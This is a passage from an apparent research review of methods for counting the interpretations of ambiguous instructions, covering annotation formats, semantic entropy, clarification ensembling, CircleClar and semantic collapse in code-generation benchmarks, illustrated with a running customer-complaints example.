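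This shows objectively that the interpretations differ for a given database, but not that people would find both plausible. The number of interpretations also reflects the dataset's design. Questions with ambiguous grammar have exactly two, and questions with vague terms have two or three. For example, a question about who issued a financial product may refer to a bank, one of its branches or both. AMBROSIA is therefore useful for testing whether a method finds known interpretations, but not for estimating how many an ordinary request has. Its definition of ambiguity also leaves out uncertainty about the output format, which is common in open-ended work.

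Because ordinary sentences have no answer to look up or query to run, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests what follows from each interpretation. It labels pairs of sentences by whether the first makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other. If it means only that both of them are married, the second sentence could be true or false. Two interpretations count as different if they lead to different labels.

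The resulting dataset, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 pairs, of which 35.2 percent are ambiguous. The researchers chose or wrote 142 of the 1,645 pairs. For the rest, two linguistics students independently labelled each pair and wrote the rewrites. One of the researchers then merged their work and added any interpretations that both had missed. Interpretations that lead to the same label count as one, and there are only three labels, so a pair can have at most three interpretations.

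Liu and colleagues chose this approach because listing every interpretation can be impractical. They cite an analysis of one collection in which 5 percent of the sentences had at least 650,000 possible meanings, counting every way of relating words such as "each" and "some". Hardly anyone would notice most of those meanings. They avoid the problem by asking only about differences that affect a particular second sentence.

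AmbiEnt also provides evidence that rewriting reduces disagreement. Nine crowd workers labelled each ambiguous pair, and their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.67 when they labelled the rewritten pairs. The researchers chose these pairs for their ambiguity, so rewriting would probably help less with typical tasks, where judges also disagree for other reasons.

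The workers accepted the genuine rewrites as possible interpretations 96.7 percent of the time, but they also accepted 46.7 percent of the distractors, which were meant to be false interpretations. The researchers made the distractors by machine-translating the original sentence into Yoruba and back, so some may have been fair paraphrases. Even so, a count of every interpretation that people accept as possible is likely to be too high.

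### Adapting the format to open-ended tasks

The rewrite format also works for open-ended tasks because it doesn't depend on short answers. An annotator can turn the manager's request into four requests, each specifying what "first" means. The rule about changing as few words as possible is also worth keeping, because it discourages annotators from adding their own requirements, such as a length for the summary, which would make two rewrites differ for reasons unrelated to "first".

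Comparing the answers to each rewrite doesn't work for open-ended tasks, because whole reports differ even when their writers interpret the task the same way. Comparing only the problems that the reports recommend would check the recommendation but not the summary, and an essay may contain nothing that a researcher could check this way.

The rule used by Lee and colleagues works for some open-ended requests. People asked how to organise a desk will make different suggestions, but one response could include them all, so the request has one interpretation. The rule also treats the meanings of "first" as separate interpretations, since a report can't recommend fixing both the parcels and the charger first. However, it would wrongly merge the two meanings of "should" in the question of whether the company should keep selling the charger, because one essay could discuss both profit and duty.

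AmbiEnt's method is easier to adapt. The sample reports proposed earlier can replace the second sentence, and the annotator judges whether each report would satisfy each rewritten instruction instead of choosing among three labels. Each sample divides the interpretations into at most two groups, so *k* samples can distinguish up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> interpretations, or 16 with four samples.

The form below adds this check to the question-and-answer pairs of AmbigQA. The entries are for the complaints task.

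| Field | Entry | Sample report that passes only under this rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| How you would carry out the instruction (complete this before looking anything up) | Count the complaints about each problem and recommend the most common | |
| Material consulted | Complaint log, repair estimates, customer accounts | |
| Words that leave something open | "first" | |
| Rewrite A | "… say what to fix first, going by the number of complaints" | Recommends fixing the late parcels, which caused 400 complaints |
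| Rewrite B | "… say what to fix first, going by the worst possible harm" | Recommends fixing the charger, which could start a fire |
| Rewrite C | "… say what to fix first, going by how quickly it can be fixed" | Recommends fixing the password page, which would take an afternoon |
| Rewrite D | "… say what to fix first, going by the revenue at risk" | Recommends fixing the invoicing errors, which affect the largest customers |
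| Are there more interpretations than you could list? | No | |
| Validator's decision | Accept A to D; reject "say which complaint arrived first", which the other annotator listed | |

Unlike the AmbigQA form, the first field records one interpretation per person. With enough annotators, it gives the share of people who chose each interpretation, which is needed to calculate entropy or an effective number. The rewrites provide the list of interpretations. The question about further interpretations replaces the option to skip a task as too ambiguous. The researcher should keep both annotators' original lists as well as the validator's version, so that the study can report the count under more than one merging rule.

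An open-ended instruction may need several of these forms. Questions in AmbigQA average nine words, whereas an instruction for a long piece of work may run to several pages and leave many things open. If "last quarter" has two meanings and "first" has four, the complaints instruction has eight interpretations. Five expressions with two meanings each would produce 32. Completing one form per expression and multiplying the counts is easier than listing every combination, but the product will be too high if some combinations make no sense.

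Min and colleagues paid workers 75 cents for each list and 15 cents for validation, so two lists and a validation cost $1.65 per question. Open-ended tasks would cost more because annotators would also have to write sample reports. If the budget is limited, annotators could write samples only for pairs of rewrites that the validator suspects are the same.

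## Sampling interpretations from language models

Language models can generate interpretations much faster than annotators can, and researchers have used them for this in two ways. Some sample outputs by having a model carry out the original instruction several times, then measure how much the results differ. Others sample interpretations by having the model write clarifications, reply as a simulated user or list the possible meanings. Sampling outputs is simpler, but the outputs can also differ because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

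### Semantic entropy

A language model chooses its words with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures this variation: the researcher groups the model's repeated answers by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups.

Suppose a model carries out the complaints task ten times, putting the late parcels first in seven reports and the charger first in three. If the researcher groups the reports by the problem they put first, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. It would be 0 if all ten reports put the same problem first, and 1 if they were split evenly between the two.

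Without the grouping, differences in wording would raise the entropy. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "December 2017" and "The world's population reached 7 billion in December 2017", which belong in one group. Two answers usually count as the same if each implies the other. A looser test merges them if either implies the other, which makes the groups broader. "The problem that could cause the worst burns" implies "a problem that could cause burns" but not the reverse, so only the looser test would merge them.

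The result also depends on the sampling settings. When Gemma 3 27B was set to pick the most likely word at each step, it always correctly named John Astin as the voice of Gomez in the *Addams Family* cartoons. With more randomness, it sometimes named Ted Cassidy. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* to show that some variation comes from the sampling itself. Scores from different tasks are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model and settings.

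Programs are easier to group than text because a computer can run them. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs from one short description and runs them on the same test inputs. If their outputs differ, it treats the description as ambiguous and asks the user to clarify it. SpecFix, Jia and colleagues' method for repairing requirements, also groups programs by behaviour, but it rewrites the requirement so that the programs agree more often.

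Comparing outputs can reveal choices that nobody would think to list. For example, reports on the complaints may differ in whether they count repeat complaints from one customer, even though a model asked what the instruction leaves open might mention only the word "first". But a mistake can look like a choice. If nine programs are correct and one has a bug, they will disagree on some inputs even when the description is clear.

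### Why outputs mix ambiguity with ignorance

A model may give two different answers because the question has two interpretations or because the model lacks the knowledge to tell which answer is right. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first case. When a model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some responses named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July. Each answer was correct for part of the year, and the question didn't specify which part.

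The other question was multiple-choice, about the energy changes when someone turns on a battery-powered flashlight. Five of ten responses chose the correct sequence, chemical to electrical to light. The other five put electrical energy first, apparently because the model sometimes overlooked that a battery stores chemical energy. The question has one interpretation, yet the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for the Canadian question if the model names each prime minister half the time.

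In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to most existing measures of uncertainty, which give a single score whether the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, variability in the output or ambiguity in the input. Semantic entropy is therefore a poor basis for excluding tasks from an oversight experiment, because excluding those with high entropy would remove many that are merely hard for the model, and these are often the ones where it needs oversight.

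Hou and colleagues' results suggest that semantic entropy responds more to ignorance than to ambiguity. They computed it for GPT-3.5's answers and found that it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 88 percent of the time on school mathematics problems and 64 percent of the time on questions that people had typed into Google. On AmbigQA, which draws on the same Google questions, it was higher for an ambiguous question than for an unambiguous one only 55 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

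A model may still not know the answer after someone resolves the ambiguity. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave GPT-3 a clarifying question about each ambiguous AmbigQA question, together with the user's reply. With every listed interpretation weighted equally, the share of correct answers rose from 23 to 41 percent, so most answers were still wrong.

To separate the two causes, Nan and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and, where the answers had high entropy, used a second model to classify the disagreement as due to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. They then added clarifications to the questions. Answers became much more consistent where the disagreement had been classified as ambiguity, but changed little where it had been classified as missing knowledge. This is reasonable evidence that the classifications were informative.

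However, the second model examined only questions with an entropy above 0.89. If that figure is in bits, the model would have skipped the ten reports on the complaints, because a seven-to-three split has an entropy just under 0.89. The threshold suits a developer who wants to investigate the model's least reliable answers, but it is too high for finding an interpretation that 30 percent of judges might hold.

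Taparia and colleagues tried to isolate ambiguity by changing only the wording of a question. They had a model write five paraphrases, collected one answer to each and calculated the semantic entropy of the answers. But a paraphrase keeps the original ambiguity. "Recap last quarter's complaints and tell me what to tackle first" still doesn't say how to decide what comes first, so a model that always ranks issues by number of complaints would get an entropy of zero.

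Clear questions can also get a high score. Five paraphrases of a question about which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on a particular date produced an entropy of 0.72, although only one title is correct. The score predicted wrong answers to trivia questions fairly well for the larger of two models (76 percent, where guessing would give 50), but it may do so by measuring sensitivity to wording rather than ambiguity.

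### Splitting the entropy with clarifications

Hou and colleagues instead had a model write clarifications, which remove the ambiguity that paraphrases preserve. If an instruction is ambiguous, the answer should depend on the clarification. If the model is ignorant, its answers should vary even after the clarification. The method, input clarification ensembling, has three steps:

1. Sample several clarifications *C* of the input *X*.
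2. Answer each clarified input several times, giving a distribution over answers *Y*.
3. Pool all the answers and split their entropy into two parts.

The split follows from the definition of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*H*(*Y*|*X*) = *I*(*Y*;*C*|*X*) + E<sub>*C*</sub>[*H*(*Y*|*X*,*C*)]

The left side is the entropy of the pooled answers. The last term is the average entropy once the clarification is known. Their difference, the mutual information *I*(*Y*;*C*|*X*), is the estimate of ambiguity.

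For the Canadian question, the clarifications might specify January 1920 and December 1920. A model that has learned the facts always answers Borden to the first and Meighen to the second. The pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit, but no uncertainty remains under either clarification, so the whole bit counts as ambiguity. For the flashlight question, the clarifications might specify disposable and rechargeable batteries. The model's answers still split evenly between the two sequences under each clarification, so the average remaining entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.

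| Case | Under clarification 1 | Under clarification 2 | Total (bits) | Credited to ambiguity | Left after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification settles the answer | Always A | Always B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clarification changes nothing | A or B, half each | A or B, half each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clarification helps | A 90 percent, B 10 percent | B 90 percent, A 10 percent | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

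The second row doesn't always mean the instruction is clear. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may guess the same way under every interpretation, and the method would then give an ambiguous instruction a score of zero. The mutual information is therefore closer to model ambiguity than to world ambiguity.

When each clarification has its own fixed answer, raising 2 to the mutual information in bits gives an effective number of interpretations. If nine in ten clarifications mention the number of complaints and the other mentions severity, the mutual information is 0.47 bits, which gives 2<sup>0.47</sup> = 1.4 interpretations. These proportions reflect how often the model wrote each clarification, and may be far from the share of people who hold each interpretation.

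The pooled answers can vary even if the model always answers the original instruction the same way, because a clarification can lead to answers based on an interpretation that the original answers don't reflect. This is an important advantage over semantic entropy, which would be zero in that case.

The method did much better than semantic entropy at detecting ambiguous questions. The table shows how often each score ranked an ambiguous input above an unambiguous one. AmbigInst contains instructions that Hou and colleagues generated with ChatGPT and made ambiguous in obvious ways.

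| Score | AmbigQA questions | AmbigInst instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9 percent | 66.0 percent |
| Mutual information, clarifications by a GPT model | 71.7 percent | 81.3 percent |
| Mutual information, clarifications from the dataset | 89.8 percent | 96.7 percent |

The AmbigQA figures come from only 200 questions, so each has a margin of error of several points, but the differences are larger than that. The gap between the last two rows suggests that finding the right clarifications is harder than using them, since better clarifications raised the AmbigQA result by 18 points with the same answering model. The clarifying model had more trouble finding the subtle ambiguities in AmbigQA, many of which annotators noticed only after consulting Wikipedia, than the deliberate ones in AmbigInst.

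The remaining entropy is harder to interpret. It estimates the model's ignorance only if all other uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the traditional definition, and they focus on the mutual information. In open-ended work, the remaining entropy would also include variation in form that the task allows.

### Simulating the user's reply

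Zhang and Choi developed INTENT-SIM to decide when an assistant should ask for clarification. It estimates how much users' intentions would vary, without using answers to the request. The model writes one clarifying question about the request, then replies to it ten times as if it were the user. An automatic test groups the replies by meaning, and the score is the entropy of the groups.

In one example, a user asked how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated replies, 80 percent chose awards won and 20 percent chose nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. But being nominated for an award doesn't mean having it, so nominations are hardly a plausible interpretation. The clarifying question introduced the second option, just as a list of meanings can lead people to accept interpretations they would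 never have thought of.

A single clarifying question can also hide interpretations. For the complaints task, a model that asks "Do you mean the most common problem or the most serious?" will rarely get replies about revenue. If it asks which quarter the manager means, the replies will not reveal different interpretations of "first". Repeating the procedure with several questions would help, but would require reporting entropies separately for each part of the instruction.

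Zhang and Choi tested whether the score could identify which of a model's answers would improve after clarification, using question answering, translation and a task about what follows from a sentence. INTENT-SIM did best in four of six combinations of task and model, but its results were modest, ranging from 50 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. The test also didn't measure ambiguity itself, because clarification won't improve the answer to an ambiguous request if the model already guesses the right interpretation.

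The models in that study were GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, and newer models would probably simulate users better. But ten replies from one model aren't equivalent to replies from ten people, such as a warehouse worker, a safety specialist and a head of sales. The model may be more consistent than such a group, or inconsistent in different ways, so an 80–20 split among simulated users is not an estimate of how human judges will split.

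*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* proposes a measure called *perceived ambiguity*, which needs no simulated user. The model rewrites the query to make it clearer, and the measure is how much information the rewrite adds. If the model turns "what to fix first" into "which problem with the most complaints to fix first" and becomes much more certain as a result, the original was ambiguous to the model. This produces a score but no list of interpretations, so a researcher couldn't use it to tell participants which interpretation to follow.

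### Listing interpretations in one prompt

The simplest method is to ask a model to list every plausible interpretation in a single response. This works for any kind of instruction and produces text that people can check, but the model may list only the obvious interpretations.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, measured how often this happens with questions about databases. In one of their examples, "return the rating of each hotel", the rating could mean the number of stars, the guests' score or both. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, listed the interpretations of each question. A second model translated each interpretation into a database query, and the researchers ran the queries and checked which reference results were reproduced.

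The model found at least one correct interpretation for about 82 percent of the questions in both AmbiQT and AMBROSIA. It found every correct interpretation for only 26 percent of the questions in AmbiQT and 17 percent in AMBROSIA, though most of these questions have only two or three. The second model may have caused some of these failures by making mistakes when it wrote the queries, but the gap between finding one interpretation and finding them all is too large to ignore.

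When asked to check its own list, the model deleted valid interpretations, so the share of complete lists fell to 14 percent in AmbiQT and 6 percent in AMBROSIA. Training another model to add missing interpretations raised the share to 53 percent in AmbiQT, which resembled that model's training data, but only to 19 percent in AMBROSIA, which has different kinds of ambiguity. A model trained to find gaps in one kind of task may therefore not find them in another.

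### CircleClar

A longer list may contain more valid interpretations, but also more invented ones. CircleClar, the method that Tang and colleagues developed for estimating model ambiguity, filters the list by checking whether a model can return to each answer after clarifying the question. For factual questions, its default version works as follows:

1. Ask the model six times to list every answer that could be correct, and merge answers with the same meaning.
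2. For each candidate answer, have the model write a clarification to which that candidate is the only answer.
3. Have the same model answer each clarification ten times, without showing it the candidate.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most common answer and appears at least six times out of ten.

The number of candidates that remain is the estimate of model ambiguity.

Suppose the candidates for the complaints task are the late parcels, the charger and the returns policy, which no customer complained about. The model can easily write clarifications for the parcels ("the problem with the most complaints") and the charger ("the problem that could cause the worst injury"), and it will usually recover both candidates from them. A clarification that leads to the returns policy is hard to write, so the model's ten answers will probably name other problems, and the filter will then remove that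 candidate.

In the second step, the model may not put the answer in the clarification unless the question already contained it. Otherwise, the model could write "say why the company should fix the returns policy first" and recover the invented answer every time.

With four candidates, the method needs 50 responses (6 lists, 4 clarifications and 40 answers), plus calls to a model that compares the answers. This is affordable for a few hundred questions, but it would be expensive if each response were a report that took several minutes to write.

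Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how reliably a model recovers a candidate. If the model gives the candidate half the time under the candidate's clarification, it has a 38 percent chance of giving it at least six times out of ten. Tang and colleagues compared CircleClar with reference lists that they built by testing which answers each model had available. For factual questions, the model had to give the candidate nine times out of ten, and the same candidate would pass that test only 1 percent of the time.

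The researchers tested four models on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, the 100 corrected questions of AmbigQA-HQ and 96 database requests from AMBROSIA. CircleClar had the highest average F1 score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. It beat both simpler methods, one list and 50 separate answers, in all eight combinations that involved AmbigQA or AmbigQA-HQ. The only method that beat it in any of those eight was a version of input clarification ensembling that kept every answer above a certain probability.

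The researchers tuned that probability threshold separately for each combination to give the rival its best score, while CircleClar used the same threshold throughout. But the reference lists come from the same kind of test that CircleClar uses, with the same prompt for answering and the same model judging whether two answers match, which probably favours CircleClar to some extent. Seven out of twelve is therefore good evidence that the filter helps but weak evidence that it is the best method available.

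Larger models needed the filter less. The researchers also ran the methods on 100 unambiguous questions, for which a perfect method would return one answer, or none if the model couldn't answer correctly. The table gives the average F1 scores for the smallest and largest models.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 48.7 | 87.7 |
| 50 separate answers | 54.2 | 88.7 |
| CircleClar | 68.7 | 87.2 |

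Filtering removed many false alternatives for the small model, but with GPT-5.5 one list did as well as the full procedure at a fraction of the cost. Tang and colleagues found that a single list also did very well on ambiguous questions when a larger model wrote it. Asking for more lists improved the two GPT models' results on AmbigQA-HQ but worsened the two Qwen models' results, perhaps because the larger models mainly err by missing answers and the smaller ones by inventing them. With a recent large model, it therefore makes sense to start with several lists and spend the rest of the budget on having people check them.

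CircleClar was also the best method overall at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for a particular model, meaning that the model could give at least two valid answers. Most of the rival scores, including Hou and colleagues' mutual information, INTENT-SIM and a modified version of perceived ambiguity, did little better than guessing. The 71.7 percent in the earlier test came from a different task, separating ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. In this test, people had already judged all the questions ambiguous, and the task was to find those for which the model knew several answers, so even a score that detected world ambiguity perfectly would not help.

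An oversight study therefore shouldn't reject those methods because of their near-chance results in this test. CircleClar's good results don't show that it measures world ambiguity well, either. It omits interpretations that the model recognises but can't answer, and it can keep a false answer that the model gives consistently. It also treats all the remaining answers as equally likely, so it provides a count but not the shares needed to calculate an effective number.

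A model can find the right number of interpretations without finding the right ones. Tang and colleagues found that a method's ranking could change when they checked the content of its answers instead of only whether it found none, one or several. If a model lists the late parcels and the returns policy, but the judges are divided between the parcels and the charger, the count is correct but one of the model's two interpretations is wrong.

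### Essays and reports

Semantic entropy fails for essays unless the researcher changes what counts as the same output. Ten essays on whether the company should keep selling the charger would give the maximum entropy of 3.3 bits even if they all followed one interpretation, because each would count as a different output. Comparing only their conclusions would instead merge different interpretations of "should", since one essay may support selling the charger because it is profitable and another because it is safe.

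INTENT-SIM and listing work for essays with little change because they compare short statements of intention. They show which interpretations of the user's request the model generates, but not whether the differences between them would matter to a judge. Finding that out requires generating outputs and comparing them by some method other than answer matching.

One possibility comes from the mathematics of input clarification ensembling. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so instead of measuring how much a clarification reveals about the essay, a researcher can measure how much the essay reveals about the clarification:

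*I*(*Y*;*C*|*X*) = *H*(*C*|*X*) − *H*(*C*|*X*,*Y*)

This avoids grouping the essays, because a judge only has to guess which of a few clarifications each essay was written for. With four equally frequent clarifications, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. If the judge always guesses correctly, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the judge can recognise only one of the four and has to guess among the other three, the mutual information is 0.81 bits.

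But a reader can sometimes tell which clarification an essay was written for even when the clarification made no important difference, because the writer may have repeated a phrase from the instruction. Reports for "most complaints" and "most damaging to revenue" might use different vocabulary and still recommend the same problem for this quarter. A better test, proposed earlier for open-ended work, is whether a report written for one interpretation would be acceptable under another.

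CircleClar could be adapted to use this test. The model would list interpretations, write a clarification for each, and produce several essays per clarification. A judge would check every essay against every clarification, without knowing which one the essay was written from. The table shows invented results for three clarifications of the charger request, with five essays each.

| Essays written for | Accepted under "Is it profitable?" | Accepted under "Does it make enough money?" | Accepted under "Is it fair to customers?" |
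|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it profitable?" | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "Does it make enough money?" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "Is it fair to customers?" | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The diagonal replaces the recovery step. Essays written for each clarification nearly always satisfy it, so the model can act on all three. A low figure on the diagonal would mean that the model can't write essays that satisfy the clarification, which would be a reason to exclude that interpretation from model ambiguity. People should still decide whether it belongs in a count of world ambiguity. The other cells replace answer matching. Almost the same essays satisfy the first two clarifications, so these two should be merged, which leaves two interpretations.

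Neither Hou and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested such a procedure, but Tang and colleagues used a rule in their database experiments that is useful for it. When a phrase could refer to either of two facts, they put queries that return the first fact, the second, or both into three separate groups. An extra column doesn't create a new group if it only provides context. A report can likewise satisfy two interpretations at once, which doesn't show that they are the same. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can treat two interpretations as the same only if reports written for each clarification also pass under the other, and can tell the writing model to follow only the clarification it receives.

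The judge should decide only whether an essay addresses the clarified request, not how well. Otherwise judgements of quality would enter a measure that is supposed to come before them. The example needs 15 essays and 45 decisions, which a model could make with little compute. The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the essays, and people should check a sample of its decisions, because a judge that can't distinguish two interpretations will merge them.

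## When model samples agree on an ambiguous task

A model's samples can all agree even when the instruction is unclear. Suppose a model carries out the complaints task ten times and puts the late parcels first in every report. The semantic entropy is zero, even though the ten people who wrote down what they took "first" to mean gave four different interpretations.

The researcher is reasoning that a model will follow different interpretations of an ambiguous task on different attempts, so a task on which all its outputs agree must have only one. This rests on four assumptions:

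1. The model knows the interpretations that people find plausible.
2. It acts on each of them at least some of the time.
3. The researcher draws enough samples to catch the rarer ones.
4. The method for comparing outputs can tell the interpretations apart.

If any of these assumptions is false, the samples may all seem to follow one interpretation even though the task admits several. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse. The assumption about knowledge is doubtful, because even the strongest model that Tang and colleagues tested could give only some of the valid answers to ambiguous factual questions.

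### Underspecified programming tasks

Richter and Papadakis tested the reasoning on three collections of programming tasks: MBPP (378 short problems for beginners), HumanEval (164 problems) and LiveCodeBench (182 competition problems). They compared the original tasks with deliberately underspecified versions from two earlier studies that Papadakis co-authored. MBPP had three such versions, one with ambiguous wording, one with missing requirements and one with contradictory requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote up to 25 programs per task, and the researchers grouped the programs by their output on the test inputs supplied with the task.

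On average, the programs diverged more when the task was underspecified. The researchers measured inconsistency as the chance that two random programs for the same task behave differently on a random test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 2.79 times as high on the underspecified tasks as on the originals. Even so, all ten programs generated for a task behaved the same way on between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the version.

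Semantic collapse also occurs on unaltered tasks. Task 294 in MBPP, mentioned earlier, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and words. Claude always wrote a program that returns the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number. Someone who saw only Claude's programs would have no sign that the task was ambiguous.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini with ten programs per task. A program is wrong if it fails the benchmark's tests.

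| Underspecified tasks | All ten programs behave the same | All the same and wrong | All the same and wrong on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3 percent | 23.0 percent | 11.1 percent |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1 percent | 32.3 percent | 11.1 percent |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1 percent | 49.7 percent | 11.1 percent |
| HumanEval | 76.2 percent | 11.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
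| LiveCodeBench | 53.3 percent | 31.9 percent | 32.4 percent |

Across all three models, the share of MBPP tasks with a single wrong behaviour rose from 10–16 percent on the original versions to 23–55 percent on the underspecified ones. Richter and Papadakis focus on these cases because a developer would receive a wrong program without any warning.

Agreement is also a problem for measuring ambiguity when the model settles on the right behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini settled on the intended behaviour in 27.3 percent of the ambiguous MBPP tasks and on a wrong one in 23.0 percent, and both groups looked equally clear. If the manager did mean the most frequent problem, a model that always recommends the late parcels is giving the right answer, but the product-safety specialist would still fail its report.

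Agreement among a model's outputs is stronger evidence that a task is clear when it occurs much more often on clear tasks than on ambiguous ones. Suppose all ten of a model's outputs agree on 80 percent of clear tasks and 50 percent of ambiguous ones, and half the tasks in a study are ambiguous. Then 38 percent of the tasks with unanimous outputs would still be ambiguous (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.40)).

Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations with a system like ClarifyGPT, which asks the user a question when the programs it generates disagree. A language model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, these conversations raised GPT-4.1-mini's share of correct programs from 36 to 51 percent, compared with 76 percent on the original tasks. Part of the remaining gap came from tasks where the system never asked a question because its initial programs agreed.

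Even when the system asked questions, they covered only the differences among its own programs. If ten reports on the complaints all rank problems by frequency but differ on whether to count repeat complaints, the system would ask the manager about repeats. The manager's answer would make the reports more consistent without revealing that "first" could mean most severe.

### Drawing more samples

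Larger samples reveal some of the missing variation. When Richter and Papadakis increased the number of programs from 10 to 25, the share of ambiguous MBPP tasks with a single behaviour fell from 73.0 to 23.8 percent for Qwen3. It fell much less for Claude (59.8 to 52.6 percent) and GPT-4.1-mini (50.3 to 43.9 percent). Most of the apparent agreement among Qwen3's programs was therefore an effect of the small sample.

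More randomness also helps a little. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the share of tasks on which all of GPT-4.1-mini's programs behaved in the same wrong way, from 15.1 to 10.3 percent on MBPP and from 38.5 to 30.1 percent on LiveCodeBench. These figures appear to describe the original tasks, so they don't show how well temperature works on deliberately ambiguous ones. A task also stops counting as collapsed as soon as one program behaves differently, even because of a bug, so some of the improvement may come from extra mistakes rather than extra interpretations.

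The formula for unanimous samples requires about 300 matching programs to show, with 95 percent confidence, that other behaviours make up less than 1 percent of a model's output. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating 300 programs for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude would cost over $391, compared with about $13 for ten programs per task. A dollar per task is affordable for short functions, but the complaints task would require generating and comparing 300 reports.

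The result would still describe only the model. If 300 reports all recommend the late parcels, the next report from the same model with the same settings will probably recommend them too, but 30 percent of judges could still care most about severity.

### Ambiguity or difficulty?

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time because a task is hard. On LiveCodeBench, making the problems underspecified barely changed how often a model's samples all showed the same wrong behaviour. The rate was 0.92 to 1.00 times the original. These failures were already common on the original problems, so difficulty probably explains most of them. The rewritten problems also kept their example inputs and correct outputs, which may have resolved much of the ambiguity in the new wording.

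Comparing each version of MBPP with the original tasks roughly controls for difficulty. For GPT-4.1-mini, ambiguous wording raised the rate of single wrong behaviours by about 12 percentage points. Contradictory requirements raised it by about 39 points, but a task that demands two incompatible things isn't ambiguous in the same way as the complaints task. The 12-point increase is therefore the better guide to how often ambiguity causes this failure.

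Even that figure is based on artificial ambiguity. Experts validated it, but real users may leave out different things. Each rewritten task also kept the original's intended program, which may be an unlikely interpretation of the new wording. In task 294, for example, most people would probably say that the maximum of 1 and 2.5 is 2.5, so Claude's interpretation is more natural than the intended one. If nearly everyone agrees with the model, the task is underspecified but will cause little disagreement among judges, as with the negation task in the experiments by Tamkin and colleagues. Richter and Papadakis compared the models with an intended program, not with the interpretations of a group of people.

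The pass rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on the incomplete MBPP tasks also look unreliable. The two models' rates are identical at all four sample sizes, probably because of a copying error. The main finding doesn't depend on them, since Claude produced a single behaviour on 60 to 66 percent of tasks in each version of MBPP.

*AmbiK* controls for difficulty more directly by pairing 1,000 clear kitchen tasks with nearly identical ambiguous versions. In one pair, the clear task is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous task is to pour it into "a mug" when the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. *AmbiK* tests methods that select a set of plausible next actions for a robot. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains more, so an ambiguous task should produce a larger set than its clear version.

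It did so in at most 44 percent of pairs for any combination of method and model, and in at most 20 percent for GPT-4. However, 58 percent of the ambiguous tasks are ones that a robot can usually resolve through common sense or knowledge of safety, such as choosing an appliance for toasting bread. A sensible model would have little reason to be uncertain about these, so even an ideal method might score only about 42 percent, which is still more than twice GPT-4's best result.

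It would also help to know how often the clear task had the larger set, since a method that chose set sizes at random could score well above zero. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. But they show that the failure isn't limited to programming and can occur when two tasks are about equally hard.

### Why a model's answers are not enough

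Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the variation in a model's answers is hard to interpret. Let *p*\* be the distribution of correct answers to a question and *p* the distribution of the model's answers. Their measure of total uncertainty has two parts:

CE(*p*\*, *p*) = *H*(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*)

The entropy *H*(*p*\*) measures how varied the correct answers are. The divergence KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) measures how far the model's distribution *p* is from *p*\*, and is zero when the two match.

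One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. They estimate probabilities of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, based on how often each answer occurs with the topic in Wikipedia. A model that gives the answers in these proportions has an entropy of 1.09 nats and a divergence of zero. Another model might give fuel 98 percent of the time and heat and oxygen 1 percent each. Its entropy is only 0.11 nats, which looks like confidence, but its divergence is 1.86 nats because it almost never gives heat or oxygen, which are also correct.

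If fuel were the only correct answer, the second model would be nearly perfect. But its outputs would be the same whether the question had one correct answer or several. Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any distribution of answers a model gives, there is one possible set of correct answers that it matches exactly and another that it is far from, so we can't determine which case applies from the model's answers alone.

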